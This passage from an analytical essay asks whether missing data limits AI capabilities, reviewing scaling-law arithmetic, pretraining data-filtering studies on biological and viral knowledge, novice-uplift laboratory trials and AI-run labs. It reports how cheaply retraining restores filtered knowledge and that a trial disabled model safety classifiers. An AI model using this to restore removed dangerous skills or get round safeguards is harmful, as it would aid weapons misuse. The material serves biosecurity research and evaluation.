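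*Where More Labels Stop Helping* (Maier, 2026) discusses a surgical model that learned from over 30 million unlabelled video frames so that it would need fewer labels from surgeons. Its developers found that the number of labels it still needed varied by task.

Patel doubts that larger models will solve the problem. He estimates that AI models need nearly a million times as much data as people do, and argues from a well-known scaling law that size alone can't close the gap. DeepMind researchers fitted the law, known as Chinchilla, in 2022:

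loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making the model larger shrinks only the middle term. If the developer has divided a fixed computing budget between N and T to minimize the loss, the middle term is β/α times the last term, or 0.82 times with the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the loss. The developer could then reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is useful but far less than a million.

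The calculation assumes that the learning method stays the same. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could design a better one inside a data centre, and that it would very likely work on real-world tasks too. Its evidence is that good learning methods tend to be general. The algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, and the human brain evolved for life on the savannah but can learn string theory. People's ability to learn from so little data suggests that Patel's million-fold gap leaves a lot of room for improvement. But nobody has yet shown such a method working in a domain where data are scarce, and even a perfect learner can't learn a fact if its data contain no evidence for it.

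### Price and timing

Substitutes exist for most inputs, but the case for sequencing fails only if they are cheap and available soon. Their price determines who can use them. If replacing a withheld dataset takes a $50 million laboratory programme, a government can probably afford it but a small terrorist group can't, so withholding the data still delays the group.

Forethought concedes in the full title of its argument that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion down. A delay is enough for sequencing if the defences arrive before the substitute does.

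Missing data may also be easier to replace for some skills than for others. A model may be able to practise designing weapons in simulation, but it needs readings from the actual site to verify a treaty. In that case, rising general capability would bring the dangerous skill first, making it more urgent to supply the data and access that the protective skill needs.

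## Does leaving data out of training keep the skill out?

Researchers can test how far general capability makes up for missing data by training two models the same way, except that they remove a chosen subject from one model's training data. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether the gap closes as models get larger. Developers also use this kind of *data filtering* as a safety measure.

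### How a filter works

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. So developers use a classifier, a program that scores each document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material, but also more harmless text. Developers then train a model from scratch on the remaining documents and test it on the removed subject, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones.

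Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data at Anthropic. They compared several classifiers on test documents that a language model had written. The most accurate classifier was a large model following written instructions, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a smaller model instead. They also tried adding the large model as a second step, but a model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the test documents were too unlike real training data.

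Filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. That effect is modest, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing.

One reason filters fail to keep a skill out is that harmless documents can contain useful fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep. Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering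 did, with less damage to biology.

Documents that a filter misses can undo much of its effect. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language from a model's training data, then repeated the experiment with only half of the data labelled, so the filter let the unlabelled half through. The resulting model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Owners who never release a dataset avoid this problem because they don't rely on a classifier to remove it.

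Developers' public accounts of their filters tend to be vague. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several frontier companies said in 2025 that they filtered harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual material and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

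### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could protect open-weight models, which anyone can modify. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as virology methods and the history of bioterrorism. The questions are not hazardous themselves.

The filter began with about 6,000 telltale terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. The strong version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker version passed suspicious documents from the final phase of training to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

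They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the proxy test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

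Filtering also withstood retraining. Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Even retraining on harmless general text quickly weakened the best alternative safeguard, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

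However, the filtered models performed well when given the missing information as context. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, as one would expect if the limit was data and not reasoning.

Filtering is a weak defence when a model can search the web for what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that in such cases the user could run the same search, so the model adds little. They also suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this weakness by connecting the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues get a similar result by training a separate module for each sensitive subject. The developer can remove the module before releasing the model to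 the public, so a single training run produces versions with and without the skill.

Filtering works better for some things than others. Other teams removed toxic text from training and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a laboratory fact should be much easier to keep out of a model than a skill such as persuasion, which the model can learn from almost anything people write.

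### The gap grows with model size

*Deep Ignorance* tested models of only one size, so it can't show whether general capability eventually makes up for the missing data. Rathi and Radford trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30. The disadvantage from both kinds of filtering grew with model size.

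Prediction improves slowly with computing power, so a factor of 7,000 in computing power can correspond to a much smaller change in a model's loss. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, training with 1/7,000 of the computing power raises the loss by a factor of 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56. Examination scores are easier to interpret. On two sets of medical examination questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

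Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their explanation is that a small model improves on virology papers mainly by learning how English and scientific writing work, which it can learn from other papers. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself, and filtering removes more of what it would have learned. They haven't tested whether the trend continues in frontier models, which are far larger and also go through extensive training after this stage.

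### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers have already filtered the training data of some released biological models. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein design model, removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

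Excluding these viruses from Evo 2's training data seems to have worked as intended. The model predicted their genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. When the researchers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. But nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the missing data, so it's unclear how good that version would have been. Brixi and colleagues also warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion.

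In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison for a different family of models. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain. The training set contained about 50 million protein sequences.

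The researchers filtered the training data in four ways, with each filter removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The second removed viral families that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8%. The team trained models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but at 3 billion they used only the full dataset and the two widest filters.

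They tested each model on three tasks:

- **Filling in hidden amino acids.** This is the task on which the models trained.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The model ranks mutations by how harmful they should be, and the score is the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.
- **Predicting contacts.** The researchers use the model's internal signals to predict which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

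Filtering viruses out of the training data made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins. It lowered contact-prediction accuracy on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed, and contact prediction on them improved slightly in the largest models.

The mutation results are the most useful for judging whether size can replace data. They compare how much filtered and unfiltered models gained as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with all viruses removed from the filtered models' training data.

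| Proteins tested | Gain, full data | Gain, viruses removed | Share of normal gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (13–60%) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (96–103%) |

At 8 million parameters, the filtered and unfiltered models performed almost equally well on viral mutations. At 3 billion, the filtered model scored 0.124 lower. Between those sizes, both models improved equally on proteins in general, but the filtered model improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins.

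### What a growing gap means

A gap between models trained with and without the data that grows with model size fits a bottleneck, in which the missing data limit how much a model benefits from getting larger. If the effects of general capability and data simply added together, the gap would be the same at every size. If larger models could work out what was missing, it would shrink. The comparison with non-viral proteins rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that filtering had made the models worse at everything.

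But the filtered models kept improving on viral mutations. Under the earlier formula for domain input, D = 20 + sG, a model limited by its data improves by s for each point of general capability (G), while a model with plenty of data improves by 1. The 36% share implies an s of about 0.36. If a skill becomes useful at a performance of 50, the filtered model would reach that level when G is about 83, instead of 50. This is only an illustration, and the wide confidence interval allows values of s from 0.13 to 0.60. Still, a filtered model can become good enough to be dangerous even as it falls further behind an unfiltered one.

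The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the damage on the fill-in task among families with enough test sequences to measure. It supplied only six of the 31 sets of viral mutation measurements but accounted for a little over half of the total drop in scores. The average drop was 0.342 on those six sets and about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviridae was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had reduced mutation scores. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was 0.018.

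Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models had learned best. Across families, filtering hurt performance most where the unfiltered models did well. The loss on influenza may have been small because models of this kind hadn't learned much about the effects of influenza mutations even when they had the data. It therefore doesn't show that a model can master influenza without influenza data. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering, so filtering might have hurt a better design more.

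Some knowledge carried over from other organisms. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, which depends on how well the virus functions. This is probably because the physics of folding is the same in every organism, whereas what makes a virus successful is more specific to viruses. Extra training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins also helped, closing 63% of the filtered model's original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another with less closely related proteins. An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed well ahead.

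The team trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped training well before the original ESM-2 developers did, but the gap was still growing then, so longer training would probably have widened it.

More importantly, a larger protein model is only better at finding patterns in sequences. It can't read a virology paper, search for a public dataset or plan an experiment. People who expect general capability to overcome data bottlenecks are often thinking of these abilities. The experiment is good evidence that size alone is a poor substitute for viral data, but we can learn little from it about an AI agent that can find the data itself.

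### The price of putting a skill back

Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the protection holds up when someone has the missing data. They trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had removed, and this restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would make it only about $8,000.

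The computing needed to attack the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* is cheap too. The safeguard resisted 10,000 steps of retraining far better than earlier methods did, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good data may be harder to obtain than computing. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting comparable material for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

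The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data. For viral proteins that cost is small, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Anyone who wants to restore the skill can get them, so the filter mainly stops people who lack the expertise or don't bother to try. If the removed data were unpublished laboratory measurements, an outsider would have to steal them or repeat the experiments. The computing would still cost about $80, but the total could be far more than most people could pay. Most of the protection therefore comes from the scarcity of the data rather than from the filtering.

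Scarcity also limits a skill in two cases where filtering doesn't. First, a developer may choose not to filter. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model whose developers trained it on viruses because they wanted a tool for studying viruses. They judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans. Their decision was reasonable, but it shows that the exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open apply only to developers who adopt them. A developer who can't get the data can't train on it even if they want to. Second, a filtered model can use a missing fact as soon as someone supplies it in context, but a user can't supply a document they don't have.

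Filtering is still useful when the developer is one of the few with access to the data. A company could train a full model for approved researchers and release a filtered version to everyone else. The filtered version would lack the skill, and outsiders would have no easy way to restore it.

The virus experiments give some support to narrow controls of this kind. In models with 650 million parameters, filtering out some viral families mostly harmed predictions for those families and had little effect on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the controls on pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could similarly reduce skill with the restricted viruses while leaving other research largely unharmed. But the experiments tested how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, not how much it would help someone cause harm, which also depends on what that person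 can do in a laboratory.

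## Does hands-on know-how still limit what AI adds to weapons work?

A beginner can follow a correct written procedure and still fail. The cells die, or the machine differs from the one in the instructions, and the beginner can't tell which step went wrong. If models can't supply this kind of skill, it is scarce without anyone having to restrict access to it, because it was never written down.

### Where the idea comes from

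The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, cyclists stay upright by steering according to a rule of physics that few of them could state, and learning the rule doesn't teach anyone to ride.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even those people sometimes didn't know which details mattered.

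Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could put into words but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. A language model could plausibly learn weak tacit knowledge from text, but it has no obvious way to pass on somatic knowledge.

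MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper based on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on judgement they had learned by working with older colleagues, for example about how far to trust a computer simulation. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, the skill could die out, and nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to build a bomb, even though Soviet scientists had detailed stolen descriptions of the American one and British scientists had worked on it.

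Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet plant received written procedures and experienced staff from the site that had developed the procedures, but still took years to reproduce the results. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, failed to make an effective biological weapon. She blamed these problems on poor organisation as well as a lack of skill, since secrecy and rigid management kept people from learning from one another.

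These histories are good evidence that documents weren't enough, but weaker evidence of how much of the delay was due to missing know-how. The Soviet and British bomb programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, and a badly run cult might have failed even with better technicians.

### Can know-how be bought?

Jia and colleagues, who are scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, think people rely too much on this barrier. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that these are much easier to acquire than expert judgement. They give rough learning times for each level:

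| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. Basic competence is therefore common, but most of these people learned in a course with a teacher to correct them, and someone working in secret has no such teacher.

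Other skills can be bought instead of learned. Commercial kits package a delicate step with instructions and tested ingredients, and contractors will perform some steps for a fee. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), notes that DNA synthesis was once confined to specialised facilities, but commercial suppliers and benchtop machines now make it widely accessible. A customer who orders DNA doesn't need to know how to make it, but the supplier sees the order and can refuse it.

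Some expert judgement may also be easier to write down than experts assume. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. Some novice tutors received a language model's account of expert teachers' methods, others received the experts' own account, and a comparison group received neither. The model explained the methods better than the experts did. Because tutoring is done in words, this is evidence about weak tacit knowledge, not muscle memory.

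In the first row of the table, a supervisor cuts the time to learn manual techniques from weeks to days. If an AI model can do the same job, beginners with a model should get further in a laboratory than beginners without one.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest test of this question, a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with only the internet, while 77 had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off.

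The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The organisers stated only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

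Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. The success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
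|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

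The same few participants also tended to succeed across tasks. At the rates in the table, one or two people in each group would have finished all three core tasks if success on one had been independent of success on the others. Instead, four did in one group and five in the other. The design explains some of this, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus. With totals this small, the main result could have reversed if one or two able people had been in the other group.

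Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result. They forecast completion rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Actual completion was lower in both groups, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

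The tasks that depended most on hands-on skill were not always the hardest. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by sight whether the cells are healthy, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so video may teach some of the hands-on skill that text can't.

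An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too small to add much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of the internet group succeeded on their second attempt.

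The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In an early version, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could take in video and sound, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The model had general information about laboratory machines but not about the equipment on that bench. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

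### Novices at the computer

Novices gain far more on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices work from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use either several leading models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, switching between the two conditions, and 47 with a technical background did the programming tasks, usually one each.

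Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

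One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about virology work, many of them with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. Someone guessing on four statements would succeed one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. Novices with the internet did no better, scoring 5.1%. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored about 22%, and novices with AI scored 27.7%.

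Models working alone have scored well above this. Chan and colleagues report 43.8% for the best model in the original study of the test, and Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the system card it published with the model in the second half of 2026. Scores on other tests are nearing the maximum. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide any information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks.

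The virology test was meant to measure practical know-how, and models now score far higher on it than specialists do. So much of what virologists consider tacit is probably weak tacit knowledge, which models can learn without hands-on practice. But a written test can only cover know-how that someone can put into a question, which leaves out skills like the feel of an instrument or a steady hand.

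### Why the two results differ

The usual explanation is that AI supplies knowledge, while laboratory work also needs skill. On this noncompensatory view, the chance of success is the chance of having a sound plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues measured something like the first factor, and the Active Site trial measured the product. If AI had multiplied the first factor by three and a half and left the second unchanged, success at the bench would have risen by the same factor. The upper end of the trial's interval for a typical task is only 2.62, so the gain at the computer doesn't seem to have carried over in full.

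The two studies used different tasks, however, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing their estimates directly. The internet group in the trial may also have started with better plans, because it was attempting common techniques with plenty of free videos and instructions, while Zhang and colleagues' questions were hard to answer by searching. One result from Zhang and colleagues' study supports the idea that AI adds less when people already have the right document. In a long virology design task, the organisers gave participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Novices with the paper and the internet scored 58%, and those who also had AI scored 53%, though refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task.

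*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, found that many of the failures in the trial had little to do with manual skill. The analysis drew on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method before doing any laboratory work. A computer can check this choice completely.

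The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. But many had ordered the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

This could have made a large difference to the result. Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, the task was partly limited by the models' reasoning, which has improved since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer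 make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Better models would not have fixed everything, because 17 of the 29 failed even with the right materials and method. The participants' habits also mattered. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial also did not test buying materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into one project, which someone acting alone would have to do.

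The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners a very large benefit. It is much weaker evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer, and nobody has published a repeat of similar size. Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on one well-known biology benchmark. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In the same article, the organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year.

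### People who already have the skill

All the participants in these studies were novices, and some critics think they were the wrong people to test. Novices lack nearly all the knowledge and skills the work requires, so even a lot of help may not be enough, whereas a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge may need only that.

The chance of success is the chance of having a sound plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. Suppose AI raises the chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 60%. A novice with a 5% chance of carrying it out goes from a 1% chance of success to 3%. A skilled biologist from a neighbouring field, with an 80% chance of carrying it out, goes from 16% to 48%. The biologist gains 32 percentage points and the novice 2, so AI would have to help 16 times as many novices to produce as many extra successes. A specialist who already had a good plan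 would gain less than the biologist, because AI could improve the plan less.

This fits the pattern Chan and colleagues describe. They expect people with some university training to benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. AI can help experts in adjacent fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. One system in their review, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and complete gene-editing experiments. Chan and colleagues also point out that organised groups can pool their skills, and that a state programme may gain little in relative terms but a lot in absolute terms.

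The evidence on how much AI helps experts comes mostly from AI companies and concerns plans, not laboratory work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent areas. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

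Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

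AI can nearly close the gap between a good biologist and a specialist, at least in written plans, but specialists were still better at noticing errors. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made mistakes of scale and presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew enough to challenge these usually caught them, while others built them into their plans. Anthropic concluded that the model can't yet replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon, but treats it as possibly able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds.

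AI may matter most for experts, but they are the group with the least evidence. Nobody has shown what happens when they take such plans into a laboratory. In its article, METR argues for starting pilot studies now, though these are harder than novice trials because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

### Laboratories that AI directs

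A model that can run experiments and learn from the results may not need anyone else's know-how. OpenAI tested part of this idea with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*, GPT-5 proposed new improvements to a standard cloning procedure over several rounds, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. The model could therefore use feedback from physical experiments, though only in a tightly controlled setting where success was easy to measure.

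Robots can also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot that then assembled DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Growing cells was the task in the Active Site trial that seemed to depend most on touch and sight. A robot with good instructions doesn't need muscle memory, and once the instructions work, its owner can copy them to every other robot of the same kind.

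People still do much of the work around these machines. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, goes further and turns ordinary written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed. AutoDNA has worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells. The person making the request may need little skill because the staff supply it.

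Choosing what to try next is a separate problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 tasks built from the private records of real drug discovery and genomics work. In each task, an agent sees everything the laboratory knew at the time of a decision and has to choose the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

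However, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. By the two-way test for a bottleneck, this points to weak judgement more than to missing facts. People develop that judgement over years of seeing experiments fail, and published papers contain little of it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly says that benchmarks tend to use images chosen for publication, so they may miss the ambiguous results and failed experiments of ordinary laboratory work.

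Automated laboratories could produce this missing record. A robot can log every attempt, including the failures that a student would discard and forget, and a developer could train a model on the logs. Know-how that once passed from person to person would then be in a dataset that its owner could sell or withhold, and that someone else could steal. Collecting the data would still take time, a well-equipped laboratory and staff to run it.

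## Does strategic advice need classified information?

Unlike most laboratory know-how, government secrets are written down, but governments keep them from nearly everyone, including the companies that train commercial AI models. A minister who asks such a model whether to impose sanctions on a neighbouring country gets an answer based on news, history and economics. The model lacks the neighbour's intercepted messages, intelligence agencies' assessments of what its leaders intend, and the minister's own plans and red lines (the points at which the government would fight or walk away). It also has few records of how the government made similar decisions before, apart from old ones in declassified archives.

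Some of this information is much easier to supply than the rest. The government already has its own plans, and an official can type them into a prompt if the model runs on a secure computer. The government has an intercept only if its spies collected one, and no intercept can reveal a decision that the neighbour's leader hasn't made yet.

### Reading secrets and training on them

A government can let a model read a secret document as context for one task, or it can train the model on the document, which can affect every later answer. Reading is easier to control, but a model can read only a limited amount at once. Suppose a foreign ministry has ten million cables of 500 words each, and its model can read 750,000 words at a time. The model can compare 1,500 cables, or 0.015% of the archive, and a search tool has to pick the right ones. Training could let the model learn patterns from the whole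 archive. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that training would help most with situations that resemble past events the public never learned about.

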